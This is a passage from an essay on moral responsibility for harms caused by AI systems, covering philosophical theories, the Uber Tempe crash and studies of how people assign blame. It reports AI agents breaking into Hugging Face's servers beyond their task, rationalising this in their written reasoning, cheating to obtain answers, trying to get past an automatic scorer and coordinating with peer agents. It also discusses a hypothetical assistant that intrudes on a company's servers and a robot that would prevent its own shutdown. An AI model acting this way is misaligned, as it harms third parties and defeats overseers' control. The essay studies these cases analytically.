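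The driver in the example had plenty of control when she picked up her keys, so this is a case of tracing, which bases blame on an earlier choice. The example therefore doesn't show that we can blame people who never had control. Matthias takes his idea of control from Fischer and Ravizza, who defend tracing, so he could agree that the driver is to blame. He and his critics disagree instead about how much the makers and users of a learning machine know when they make their earlier choice.

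The test is also too broad. Every driver knows that cars sometimes hit cyclists. If knowing this and driving anyway were enough, a sober and careful driver would be responsible for hitting a cyclist who swerved in front of her. The epileptic driver's choice is bad because the risk is so large. If she had gone ten years without a seizure and her doctor had cleared her to drive, most of us would feel sorry for her. Lauwaert and Oimann say only that such people are candidates for punishment and may not receive any. Even that seems harsh for someone who took a reasonable risk. They name the occupant of a self-driving car as one of the most obvious culprits, although she may have chosen the car because it was safer than driving herself.

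They also concede that there may be a responsibility gap when nobody could have foreseen the harm. But they deny that a loss of control is enough to create one, and they seem to be right about that.

Another way to connect the harm to a person is to reject step 4 and treat the harm as something that person did unintentionally. If I reach for the salt and my sleeve knocks over your wine, I have spilled your wine. It is less clear that what an AI system does counts as a person's action in the same way. "Y exposed those files without meaning to" sounds natural, but "Alice broke into Z's servers without meaning to" doesn't, since she was asleep and had told the assistant to ask first. Even if the harm was someone's action, they may not be to blame, because people do plenty of things by accident that nobody holds against them. Calling the harm someone's action gives a better reason to ask them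 to make amends than to blame them.

### Too many people to ask

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that AI accidents leave us with too many responsible people, not too few. By "responsible" he means *answerable*. Others can fairly ask an answerable person to explain what she did and why, and those she harmed may be entitled to a reply. Kiener thinks someone is answerable for a harm, even if she wasn't at fault, when she helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against harm of that type.

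His model is the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We don't blame the driver for the accident, but we would think very badly of him if he called it bad luck and said it had nothing to do with him. The parents can ask him what happened, and he owes them an answer, even if he can only say that he did his best and it wasn't enough.

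Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who argued that a reason doesn't disappear when we fail to act on it. A father who doesn't get his children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The lorry driver can no longer avoid hitting the child but still has a reason to do the next best thing, which includes facing the parents.

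In Kiener's next example, Carol writes software that makes a car speed up when its sensors detect a clear road, but the software occasionally mistakes a short gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, buys tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Both Carol and Dan are answerable, and so is anyone else who contributed, such as testers, interface designers, safety consultants and regulators. Kiener rejects the idea that responsibility is like a pie, where more people means smaller slices. Someone who played a small part still has an obligation to answer, though it may be weaker.

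The family can't get answers from everyone involved, and picking out a few people would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that someone suitable can solve this practical problem by stepping forward, which gives others permission to hold that person answerable.

One objection is that nobody has yet found anyone to blame. Kiener replies that there is a responsibility gap only when responsibility is both needed and absent. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, and we don't feel that anything is missing. Once victims can reliably get answers, he doesn't see what blame would add unless the answers show that someone was at fault. His reply challenges step 5, and it works well in the lorry driver's case.

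Kiener's view works less well for new kinds of harm, because it requires that the person had a duty to guard against harm of that type. Carol obviously had a duty to prevent crashes. If nobody could have expected an errand assistant to break into a server, it isn't obvious that anybody at Y had a duty to guard against that. The view therefore helps most with strange instances of a familiar harm, and Matthias's worry could still apply to unfamiliar kinds of harm.

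### Many hands

When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to say how responsible each of them is. Philosophers call this the *problem of many hands*, and it is much older than AI. Lauwaert and Oimann give the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else hadn't checked them, and the designers hadn't given the captain a warning light.

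Lauwaert and Oimann don't count this as a responsibility gap, because several people on the ferry were plainly to blame and the only difficulty was working out their shares. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, thinks the supposed gap in AI is always a similar problem. Either we look for individuals to blame and have a problem of many hands, or we stop looking for individuals and have to accept that a group, such as a company, can be responsible in its own right. Either way, the trouble would have more to do with how people work together than with machines that learn.

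Suppose 40 people at Y worked on the assistant, each of them skipped one small check, and the leak would not have happened if any one of them had been more careful. Each deserves a mild reproach, but 40 mild reproaches don't seem to match the harm to thousands of strangers who have lost their privacy, and in some cases their savings. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility gaps*, defines a gap as a mismatch of this sort, where the leading theories attribute less responsibility to people, alone or together, than we firmly intuit they bear. Blaming the company could make up the difference, since it could have put somebody in charge of the checks.

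Now suppose that all 40 did their checks well. Then there is no fault to divide among them, and the company may have had no better way to organise the work. The problem of many hands explains how blame gets lost or divided among many people in a large organisation, but it doesn't help us judge a case where nobody in the organisation did anything wrong.

### Control gaps

*The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023) argues that there are no responsibility gaps. If a harm is blameless, no blame is missing, and if it isn't, somebody deserves the blame, even if only indirectly, such as a manufacturer who sold a machine that was too dangerous or a regulator who allowed it. So step 5 can't be true when the earlier steps are. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) calls the concept of a responsibility gap incoherent.

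The argument's weakness is that it treats blame as all or nothing. The 40 people who each skipped a check deserve some blame, but less than the leak seems to warrant. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could fairly reply that our feelings mislead us, because a big disaster makes us want to assign more blame than anyone deserves. This is often true. After a plane crash, for example, people look for someone to blame long before they know whether anyone was at fault.

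Hindriks and Veluwenkamp are more worried about *control gaps*. A machine with a great deal of causal control over what happens to people ought to respond to reasons, such as a person standing in the way, as a responsible agent in its place would. If it falls short of that, there is a control gap. The care-home robot that hurt a man's shoulders could easily lift him, but it didn't ease off when it was pulling too hard. That control gap existed before anyone got hurt, and an engineer could have looked for it. The proposal is attractive because it gives people something to do before an accident. It is less useful for telling the injured man whether he may be angry with anyone.

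Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two others. An *epistemic responsibility gap* is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame. For example, if Y kept no records, Z might never learn that an engineer had ignored a failed test, and better records would help with that. A *control misalignment* is a wrong distribution of control. It exists if the assistant can force its way into a server at midnight while the one person who could stop it is asleep, and a better design would help to correct it.

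### Gaps worth keeping, and a different gap

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that machines can leave nobody responsible and thinks this is sometimes a good thing. He focuses on choices where every option wrongs somebody. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients, aged 80 and 50, has to let one of them die. She may torment herself for years, and other people may punish her for a decision that had no right answer. She could hand the decision to a committee, but its members would suffer instead. A machine doesn't suffer, so if the hospital lets a reliable system choose, nobody has to carry the burden, as long as we don't then insist on holding a person responsible.

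The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that people who delegate a decision keep their responsibility for it. If a hospital's managers would have been responsible for dividing up the budget themselves, they are still responsible when they ask software to do it. Danaher answers that choosing a fair way to decide is different from making the decision, which is why we use arbitrators. He also thinks we shouldn't have blamed the managers for a tragic choice in the first place.

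Danaher is more persuasive about the doctor's guilt than about the machine. Somebody has to decide how much the software should count a patient's age, and as he discusses, writing that into code makes the choice more explicit. The burden may move to whoever makes that choice. He also admits that companies could use his argument to avoid blame, and he limits it to tragic choices. Most of the accidents in question aren't tragic in his sense. When the assistant leaked those files, for example, nobody had to choose between two duties.

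According to Champagne, Peter Königs holds that the responsibility gap exists but isn't a problem. Lauwaert and Oimann also argue that a gap might do little damage, because we can prevent the next accident by repairing the system and show respect for a dead soldier by giving him a funeral. The point about repairs is a good one. But we also honour people who die of old age with funerals, so holding one doesn't help the soldier's family learn whether anyone wronged him.

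In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) argue that the debate about responsibility for AI has focused on the wrong gap. They call knowledge and control "a red herring", because people often lack both even without AI. Psychologists have found that we make choices under influences we don't notice and then invent reasons for them, although Vallor and Vierkant acknowledge that researchers dispute how reliable some of these findings are. We still hold each other responsible, and they think we do so largely to make one another more responsible in future. If your anger hurts me, I take more care. This works only if someone is exposed to the anger, and they think that with AI systems, increasingly nobody is.

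One paper compares two patients who become permanently disabled because of a wrong diagnosis. A doctor misjudged the first patient's symptoms. She can no more explain her error than an engineer can explain a neural network's, but both she and the patient know that she has to answer for it. The second patient got his diagnosis from an AI system. A medical professional on the product team checks samples of the system's results but has never met him. Nobody knows whether she, the data scientist or the person who built the model should answer to him, and none of them has to face him in person.

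Vallor and Vierkant then suppose that a single medic had invented, built and deployed the system. She might understand its mistake no better than the team did, yet she would clearly have to answer for it. The machine is equally opaque in both cases and only the number of people behind it differs, so opacity isn't what leaves the patient with no one to talk to. The medic might still not be to blame, since she could have taken every reasonable precaution.

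Being exposed to anger isn't enough to make someone the right person to blame either. When an automated system cancels a flight, a stranded passenger takes his anger out on the employee at the airport desk, although she can do almost nothing about it and both of them know she is the wrong person.

### Four kinds of gap

Some of these authors disagree less than they appear to, because they are talking about different things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four gaps, which the second patient could meet all at once:

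- There is a *culpability gap* if nobody deserves blame for his disability.
- There is a *moral accountability gap* if nobody involved can explain themselves to him.
- There is a *public accountability gap* if the health service can't explain to citizens what its system did.
- There is an *active responsibility gap* if nobody, before the error, saw it as their job to prevent it.

The first three gaps concern what happens after the harm, and the active responsibility gap concerns what people do beforehand. Matthias wrote about culpability, but many of his critics respond with a point about one of the other gaps.

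| View | What it rejects in Matthias's argument | Gap it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Lauwaert and Oimann | That blame requires control over the machine | Culpability |
| The harm as a person's unintentional action | That what the machine does belongs to no person | Moral accountability, perhaps culpability |
| Kiener | That nobody is responsible, and that we need more than answers | Moral accountability |
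| Llorca Albareda | That learning machines raise a new problem | Culpability, of individuals or of groups |
| Hindriks and Veluwenkamp | That a harm can call for blame nobody deserves | Culpability, which they replace with something closer to active responsibility |
| Danaher | That a gap is always bad | Active responsibility, and culpability as a result |
| Vallor and Vierkant | That the trouble comes from lost knowledge and control | Moral accountability and active responsibility |

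So when Kiener says there is an abundance of responsibility and Matthias says there is none, both could be right. Carol may owe the family an explanation without deserving any blame. Writers also use the word "gap" in different ways. Lauwaert and Oimann say that someone who treads in chewing gum doesn't face a responsibility gap, because a culprit exists even if he can't find out who it is. Veluwenkamp calls this kind of situation an epistemic gap.

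The distinctions matter in practice because closing one gap can leave the others open. A hospital could satisfy the public by publishing a thorough report on the wrong diagnosis without anyone speaking to the patient. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want to address all four gaps through "meaningful human control", which means designing the people and machines together so that the whole system responds to the relevant human reasons and fits human abilities.

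### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel as the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash.

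| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and "other" |
| 1.2 | The software identified a bicycle in the car's path and a risk of collision, but a built-in delay held back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, an alarm sounded and the car began to slow down |
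| 0.02 | Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel |

The car was still doing about 39 miles per hour when it hit her. By a rough calculation, braking hard as soon as the software identified the risk would have slowed it to under 20.

Engineers had made the decisions that mattered. They added the delay because the software raised too many false alarms. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it couldn't work out that she was crossing the road. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and relied on the safety driver to handle emergencies.

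The NTSB found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone throughout the trip, and it named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. But it also found that Uber had assessed risks badly, supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. The NTSB also mentioned Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

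In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez, the only person convicted, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for an accident and so protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. As Danaher recounts, Elish argues that this is unfair to the users of automated driving systems, who typically have no say in their design or operation.

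Vasquez only partly fits the description, because she wrongly looked at her phone when her job was to watch the road. But a person who deserves some blame can also be given blame that others deserve. Uber put her alone in a car that drove itself well enough that watching it was boring, hardly checked whether she was paying attention, and gave her an alarm a fifth of a second before impact. Anyone who has supervised a dull, reliable machine for hours will understand her lapse, and a careful company would have planned for it.

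The Tempe crash is a poor example of a responsibility gap, though it is often the first one people give. People chose the delay and the disabled brakes and could have chosen otherwise. Neither was something the car had learned on its own, so Matthias's step 2 fails. There is plenty of blame to assign, and thanks to the NTSB we know a fair amount about who deserves it, so Veluwenkamp's epistemic gap is small. Danaher's argument doesn't apply, because braking for a woman in the road isn't a tragic choice.

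The replies that look beyond the driver do better. On Kiener's view, the engineers, the managers and perhaps some state officials all owed Herzberg's family an answer, and it was unjust to single out one of them. Llorca Albareda's alternatives both fit, since many people contributed and the company as a whole was at fault for poor supervision and planning. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would find an obvious control gap in software that could steer a car at 40 miles per hour but couldn't respond properly to a pedestrian in the wrong place. Vallor and Vierkant would notice that it was Vasquez who had to face a judge. By contrast, Lauwaert and Oimann advise looking first at the user, who in this case was Vasquez. Their conditions would cover the managers equally well, but a court that started with the user might never consider the managers.

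Of the four gaps, the gap in active responsibility stands out at Uber. Too few people there saw it as their job to ask what would happen if the software made an error while the driver was looking down.

### When everyone took care

We can imagine the Tempe crash without its faults. Two alert people sit in the car. The company has tested its software with pedestrians crossing everywhere, in the dark and in the rain, with bicycles, prams and shopping trolleys. There is no delay on the brakes. An independent reviewer has looked at the evidence and agreed that the car is much safer than a human driver. Then one night, the reflection from a shop window falls across a woman's patterned coat and makes the software miss her for a second and a half. No reasonable test would have revealed this problem. The people in the car can't react in time, and the woman dies.

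Matthias would call this a responsibility gap. Lauwaert and Oimann allow that there may be one if nobody could have foreseen the failure. But they could also say that the company foresaw a death of this general kind, because it knew its cars would occasionally hit someone. That is true, and it would make the company open to punishment for doing something permissible that saved lives. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would say that the death is blameless, so there is no blame to assign.

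A comparison with human drivers strongly supports their view. If a careful driver had failed to see the woman because of the same reflection, we would call it a terrible accident, and nobody would insist that someone must be to blame. It is hard to see why replacing the driver with software should create a need for blame.

The two accidents still differ. The human driver would have been at the scene, probably in tears, and the woman's family could have seen that he understood what had happened. If software was driving, the family may get a letter from a company that will send the same car out again the next morning. Vallor and Vierkant consider the absence of such a person a real loss, even if nobody did anything wrong. Kiener thinks an engineer or a manager can make up for it by going to the family and answering their questions.

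These authors still disagree about whether that would be enough. Suppose the family hears the whole story from someone with the power to change the software, believes it, and is still angry. Kiener would ask them what blame could add. The family might answer that nobody at the company will live with the death for the rest of their life, as a driver who killed someone would.

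## Can the AI system itself intend harm or deserve blame?

Matthias thought that a learning machine's actions are its own, but that a machine can't be blamed for them. His critics dispute nearly everything else he argued, but mostly don't challenge the claim about blame. That claim deserves a closer look, because a system may choose a harm as a means to its goal even when no person intended it. Alice's assistant broke into Z's servers to get the document stored there, and nobody would call that an accident if a human secretary had done it.

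### What the agents wrote

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 generated written reasoning as they worked, and OpenAI published extracts. One agent noted that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential and wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized." It added that this could be risky, then wrote, "Yet goal solution." METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) quotes another agent, which acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of its task and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

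An employee who put that in an email would have more or less confessed, but it's less clear what the same words show about a language model. As IMDA warned about Alice's assistant, such text may not be an accurate record. A model has also learned from human writing what people tend to say before they break a rule, so it could produce the qualm and the excuse because they usually appear together.

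Still, there is some evidence that what the agents wrote was connected to what they did, because the two changed together in some cases. One agent wrote that its task covered a test target and not Hugging Face, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on their shared message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote that authorisation had arrived, and continued. A few others wrote that the attack was unethical and took no part in it.

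The agents' motives are harder to determine. METR used AI to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and an agent could have several. It found that 97 were interested in the automatic scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 in getting shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 in helping the other agents. METR didn't have time to check the labels carefully. It also searched all its transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, but none of them did so.

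The records are decent evidence that these systems had information about the boundary they were crossing, and that this information rarely stopped them. They are weaker evidence of what the agents were trying to achieve. Asking what an agent would have done in different circumstances helps to determine that.

### A test for intention

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives a definition of intention that could apply to a machine. It starts from an agent that assigns probabilities to the results of its actions and chooses the action with the highest expected value. Roughly, such an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected whether the outcome occurred. The definition doesn't mention feelings or consciousness.

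Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found faults in the earlier version, including that it allows an agent to intend something it doesn't believe it can influence. They compare what the agent did with something else it could have done. The agent intended an outcome if the alternative would have been just as good for it had the alternative been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome.

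Their first example is Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car in the process. Bob intended to get the money, because he wouldn't have burned the garage if the money were coming anyway. He knew the fire would destroy the car but didn't intend that, because he would still have lit the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

The same test works on the midnight booking. Suppose a place in the class is worth 10 points to the assistant and the effort of breaking in subtracts 1 point. Breaking in then scores 9. Waiting for Z's service to return takes no effort, but it scores 0 because the class fills up.

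| Outcome | What if waiting had brought it about too? | Did the assistant intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant has Alice's document at midnight | Waiting would have scored 10, so there would have been no reason to break in | Yes |
| The assistant has access to Z's servers | The document would have been within reach, so waiting would again have scored 10 | Yes, as a means |
| Strangers' files are public | Waiting would still have scored 0 | No |
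| Z has more downtime | Waiting would still have scored 0 | No |

The intrusion is therefore a harm the assistant intended, but it is incidental for Y, since nobody there wanted it. The leak is incidental for both. Ward and colleagues give a similar example of a robot that fetches coffee. If someone might switch the robot off before it gets back, and it can prevent this, it intends to do so, although its makers only asked for coffee. Engineers call such an aim an *instrumental goal*, one that a system pursues because it helps with something else.

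Agents often act for more than one reason, and no single reason may be enough. Ward and colleagues imagine a woman who gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and pay less tax, but who would keep her money if giving brought only one of these benefits. Under their full definition, she intends the smallest set of outcomes that, if she got them without giving, would make keeping her money just as good. She therefore intended all three benefits, but not the newsletter she also received. Something similar may be true of the agents at Hugging Face, most of which had several of the motives on METR's list.

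An agent's intentions also depend on what it believes, even when the belief is false. Many of the agents had already obtained the answer to their task by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they got it. According to OpenAI, its version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results. The agents were still trying to get past the scorer, just as a burglar who breaks into an empty safe is still trying to steal.

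### Where the test gives out

Whether a harm counts as intended can depend on how we describe the outcomes. Suppose the assistant got hold of Alice's document by changing a setting that made every file on Z's servers public. If we list "Alice's file is public" and "strangers' files are public" as separate outcomes, the assistant needed only the first, so it didn't intend to expose the strangers' files. If we list a single outcome, "Z's files are public", it did intend to expose them. This is the same problem of closeness that arose in the case of the fat man in the cave. The mathematics makes the disagreement precise, but it doesn't determine which list to use.

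It's also hard to know what a real system believes and values, so Ward and colleagues offer a version that relies only on behaviour, and they apply it to language models. Y could run the assistant a hundred times with Z's service down and a hundred times with the document available. If the assistant broke in only when it couldn't open the document, that would be good evidence that it broke in to get it, and Y wouldn't have to trust what the assistant wrote about its reasons.

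This version matches the original definition only if the agent reliably adapts to its situation and does so only to get more of what it values. Today's assistants don't always do that. An assistant often rewarded in training for getting past barriers might break in even with the document already open. That would look more like a habit than a plan. Under the test, the assistant would not count as intending to get the document, even though the break-in could do as much damage as a planned one.

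### A number for blame

Intending an outcome is not the same as deserving blame for it, and Halpern treats the two separately. His measure of blameworthiness looks at how much more likely an action made a bad outcome, and at how costly it would have been to do something else. For an action a, an alternative a′ and a bad outcome φ, it is

δ × (N − extra cost of a′) ÷ N

Here δ is the probability of φ after a minus the probability of φ after a′, or zero if that is negative. The extra cost is also zero if the alternative costs no more. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action. It reflects how much cost should count as an excuse, and a larger N gives cost less weight. If there are several alternatives, the highest result counts.

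Suppose the break-in had a 30% chance of exposing strangers' files, and waiting had none. Waiting would have lost the assistant the class, worth 10 points, while breaking in took 1 point of effort, so waiting was 9 points worse for the assistant. If N is 100, the assistant's blameworthiness for the leak is 0.3 × 91 ÷ 100, or about 0.27. If N is 20, it's 0.3 × 11 ÷ 20, or about 0.17. The assistant's loss from waiting matters because, in Halpern's example, we don't usually blame someone for failing to save a stranger if he would have had to give up his own life to do it.

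The probabilities are the agent's own estimates before it acts. If the assistant had put the chance of a leak at zero, its score would be zero, so Halpern has to add that the agent's beliefs must be reasonable. That requirement reopens the dispute over what someone should have foreseen. The measure also produces an odd result when many agents cause the same harm. If hundreds of agents were attacking the same company, each would score close to zero because the others would have taken its data anyway.

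A more basic limitation is that the formula works for anything with probabilities and preferences. One could calculate a score for a chess program that sacrifices a pawn it could have saved. The formula compares the choices of someone we already consider a fit target for blame, but it can't establish whether a machine is one.

### The case for blaming the machine

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) argue in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* that some AI systems can deserve blame in one limited sense. Suppose one woman steps on your foot because somebody pushed her, and another does it because she wants to hurt you. Your foot hurts equally, but only the second woman's action shows something bad about her. You can fairly call her cruel and disapprove of what she did. Philosophers call this blame in the *attributability* sense, and it doesn't require you to feel angry or think anyone should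 punish her.

Altehenger and colleagues' main example compares two taxi drivers. Travis cares only about profit. Late one night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. Stopping would take time, his passengers aren't looking, and nobody will ever know, so he drives over the man. Tesber is a self-driving taxi whose only goal is to maximise profit. It detects a man in the same position, calculates that running him over is the most efficient option, and does so. We call Travis ruthless because he is indifferent to the man's life. Altehenger and colleagues ask why we shouldn't say the same of Tesber.

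The obvious objection is that a car can't be indifferent in the way a person can, because it can't care about anything. One reply uses a theory from Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, on which caring about something means wanting it for its own sake. On this theory, someone is blameworthy for an action if they did it because they lacked a desire for something right or good, such as not killing people. So the argument for blaming the car, Tesber, works only if Tesber can have desires, lacks the desire not to kill people, and acted as it did because it lacked that desire.

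Whether Tesber can have desires depends on what desires are. If desiring something means tending to do whatever one expects will bring it about, Tesber desires profit. The same is true if a desire is a state whose function is to produce such behaviour, provided a designer can give a state that function. On Arpaly and Schroeder's view, to desire something is to have a learning system that treats it as a reward, and many AI systems learn from rewards. The only serious obstacle is the view that desires are dispositions to feel pleasure or displeasure, and Altehenger and colleagues say even this view leaves the question open until we know what feelings depend on.

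The reward view fits a system in training better than a finished product. If Y stopped training its assistant before selling it, the assistant was no longer learning from rewards on the night of the break-in. Taken literally, the view might imply that the assistant had desires during training and lost them when training ended. One could probably repair the view by saying that a desire can outlast the learning that produced it, but then the desire looks much more like a tendency to act, as in the simpler view.

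The last part of the argument is that an absence can explain an outcome only if the missing thing was a realistic possibility. Crops can fail because the rain didn't come, but not because aliens didn't bring eternal life to Earth, even if the crops would have survived in that case. Altehenger and colleagues think a desire not to kill was a realistic possibility for Tesber, because its programmers could have given it one. They use the same point to explain why their theory doesn't condemn rattlesnakes and toddlers, who couldn't easily have had such a desire.

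The argument is weakest here. Tesber differs from a snake in that engineers could easily have built it to avoid killing people and didn't, which seems a much better reason to blame the engineers than to blame the car. It's also odd that a car should become more blameworthy as it becomes easier for other people to fix.

Real systems are also less consistent than Tesber. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model would attack computer infrastructure during the same hacking exercises. Running the model with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product could cut the rate more than 100-fold. We would hesitate to call a person ruthless if a page of instructions could change his behavior that much, even though people also behave differently in different surroundings.

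It's also unclear what we would be blaming. Many agents can run on one model, and some of them may well have joined the attack while others refused. If so, it's hard to say whether the model was indifferent to the law. We could blame each run separately, but a run ends when its task does, and the company can immediately start another from the same model.

### Suffering, answering and understanding

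One reason to think machines can't deserve blame is that they can't be punished. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that only someone who can be punished can be morally responsible. Punishment means making a wrongdoer suffer for what he did, and machines can't suffer. OpenAI quarantined the model behind most of the attack to keep other people safe, and nobody at the company seems to have thought of this as punishment.

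Altehenger and colleagues can accept all of this, since they don't claim that Tesber deserves punishment. We can think someone is cruel without wanting him to suffer. They give a similar reply to Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, who say that robots are like victims of manipulation because people designed their goals. If evil neuroscientists had made Travis ruthless, it might be unfair to punish him, but he would still be ruthless.

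That reply seems right about the word "ruthless", but the word wouldn't help the family of the woman in the patterned coat, who was killed by a carefully tested car. They wanted somebody to have to live with her death. Calling the car ruthless would also be false, because it had no goal that her death served and was built to stop for pedestrians.

Answering for what one did is a separate requirement. The philosopher Daniel Tigard has defended the view that machines can be blameworthy in a sense connected with answering. An AI system can easily produce an apology and an explanation, but the explanation may be inaccurate, and a later copy of the system may have no record of the incident. When a lorry driver tells a child's parents what happened, they also learn something about how he regards it. They would not learn this from an AI assistant, because it would apologise in the same words to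 anyone who asked, for almost anything.

Understanding is the hardest of the three to judge. One agent used the word correctly when it wrote that an attack was "clearly unethical", but neither its text nor its behaviour settles whether it understood why breaking into a company's servers wrongs the people there. Altehenger and colleagues don't need to settle this, because their theory allows someone to be blameworthy simply for lacking a good desire. But without requiring understanding, it is harder to exclude simpler machines. An old lift that closes its doors on someone's arm also lacks any tendency to avoid hurting people, and its makers could have fitted a sensor. Presumably the lift is exempt from blame because it doesn't work out how to achieve anything. But then blame depends heavily on where planning begins, which is a strange place to draw a moral boundary.

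Altehenger and colleagues have established that it can be accurate to describe a system as indifferent to people's safety, and reasonable to object to it for that reason. This is a narrower claim than the title of their paper suggests. A buyer might well want to know that an assistant is indifferent in this way. But the judgement works much like a serious warning about a product, and it lacks most of what victims want from blame.

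### Does it let people off?

Blaming the machine needn't excuse anyone else. If Travis's employer had trained him to ignore people in the road, both would be to blame. Luciano Floridi has argued that when a harm results from a network of people and machines, every part of the network can be responsible, whether or not any part was at fault. On such views, blaming the assistant does not reduce Y's responsibility.

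In practice people may not reason like that. Danaher has warned that if we badly want someone to blame and no suitable person exists, we may choose an unsuitable one. Kneer and Christen (2024) distinguish two versions of this danger in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*. People may make an honest mistake about blame, condemning an engineer who took every precaution or excusing one who didn't. Companies may also encourage the mistake, for example by saying "our AI went rogue", which presents the machine as the one that acted.

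OpenAI's own account shows how easily language can shift blame to AI systems. It describes agents that "exploited" flaws and "set their sights on" the company's networks, which is a natural way to tell the story. OpenAI also acknowledged gaps in its own safeguards and monitoring, but readers who remember only the vivid phrases will blame the agents.

### How people judge

Kneer and Christen tested how people divide blame between a machine and the person who sent it. They recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany, and kept 307 after removing those who failed an attention check, answered too quickly or weren't native speakers. Everyone read about a general who sends an aircraft to bomb an enemy factory, and a pilot who instead bombs surrendering soldiers. For some participants, chosen at random, the pilot was an experienced human, and for the others it was an AI system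 able to make its own decisions. Participants rated how responsible the pilot and the general were from 1 to 7.

The general hadn't ordered the killing, so in the version with the AI pilot, no human intended the harm. Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong in both versions. They held the human pilot more responsible than the AI pilot, and they held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI. The table gives the size of each difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

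| Country | Participants | Human pilot rated above AI pilot | General rated higher when he sent the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 87 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 117 | 1.22 | 0.73 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, the German figure for the pilots would mean that about 89% of the ratings for the human were above the average for the AI. The AI pilot's average rating for moral responsibility was still clearly above the middle of the scale in the United States and Germany, and near the middle in Japan. Sparrow had predicted that we would baulk at holding a robot morally responsible, but these participants didn't.

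When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings for the pilot and the general, they found no significant difference between the human and AI versions in any country. Participants seem to have wanted to assign roughly the same total responsibility in each case and moved some of it from the pilot to the general. Kneer and Christen take this as support for Danaher's worry that people will look for someone to blame even when philosophers can't find anyone.

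They also say that people partly excuse those in charge when a machine does the work. Their figures support this in only one respect. The general who sent the AI got less blame than a human pilot, but more than a general who sent a human pilot. A 2022 study they cite, by Till Feier and colleagues, is more worrying. It found that people in charge escaped punishment more often when they delegated a task to a machine than to a person.

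Everyday accidents may produce a different pattern. In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about cases where a car driven jointly by a human and a machine kills a pedestrian. If only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more. If both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less than the human. This looks much like the Tempe crash, where a court convicted only the safety driver. In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues compared judgements of people and machines across many situations and concluded that we tend to judge people by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

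Hidalgo's pattern would make sense if people thought machines had no intentions worth asking about, but it doesn't fit well with the finding that people hold machines morally responsible. The wider evidence on blame is also mixed. Kneer and Christen mention one study of real events in which participants judged AI less harshly than people, and several others in which they blamed it as much or more. How much people blame AI seems to depend on the story, the kind of machine and how bad the result was.

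The ratings may also depend on how participants understood "morally responsible." It could mean that the AI pilot deserves punishment, that it should explain itself, or that it did something bad for bad reasons. A participant who gave the AI a 5 might have meant only the last of these, which is close to what Altehenger and colleagues defend. Kneer and Christen first asked about causing the deaths, so that people wouldn't confuse this with moral responsibility, but they didn't separate these three meanings. They also tested only one story, about a war crime, in three rich countries, and they don't know why people blamed the AI. Participants may have overestimated what it understood, or talked about it as if it had a mind because that's the easiest way to follow the story.

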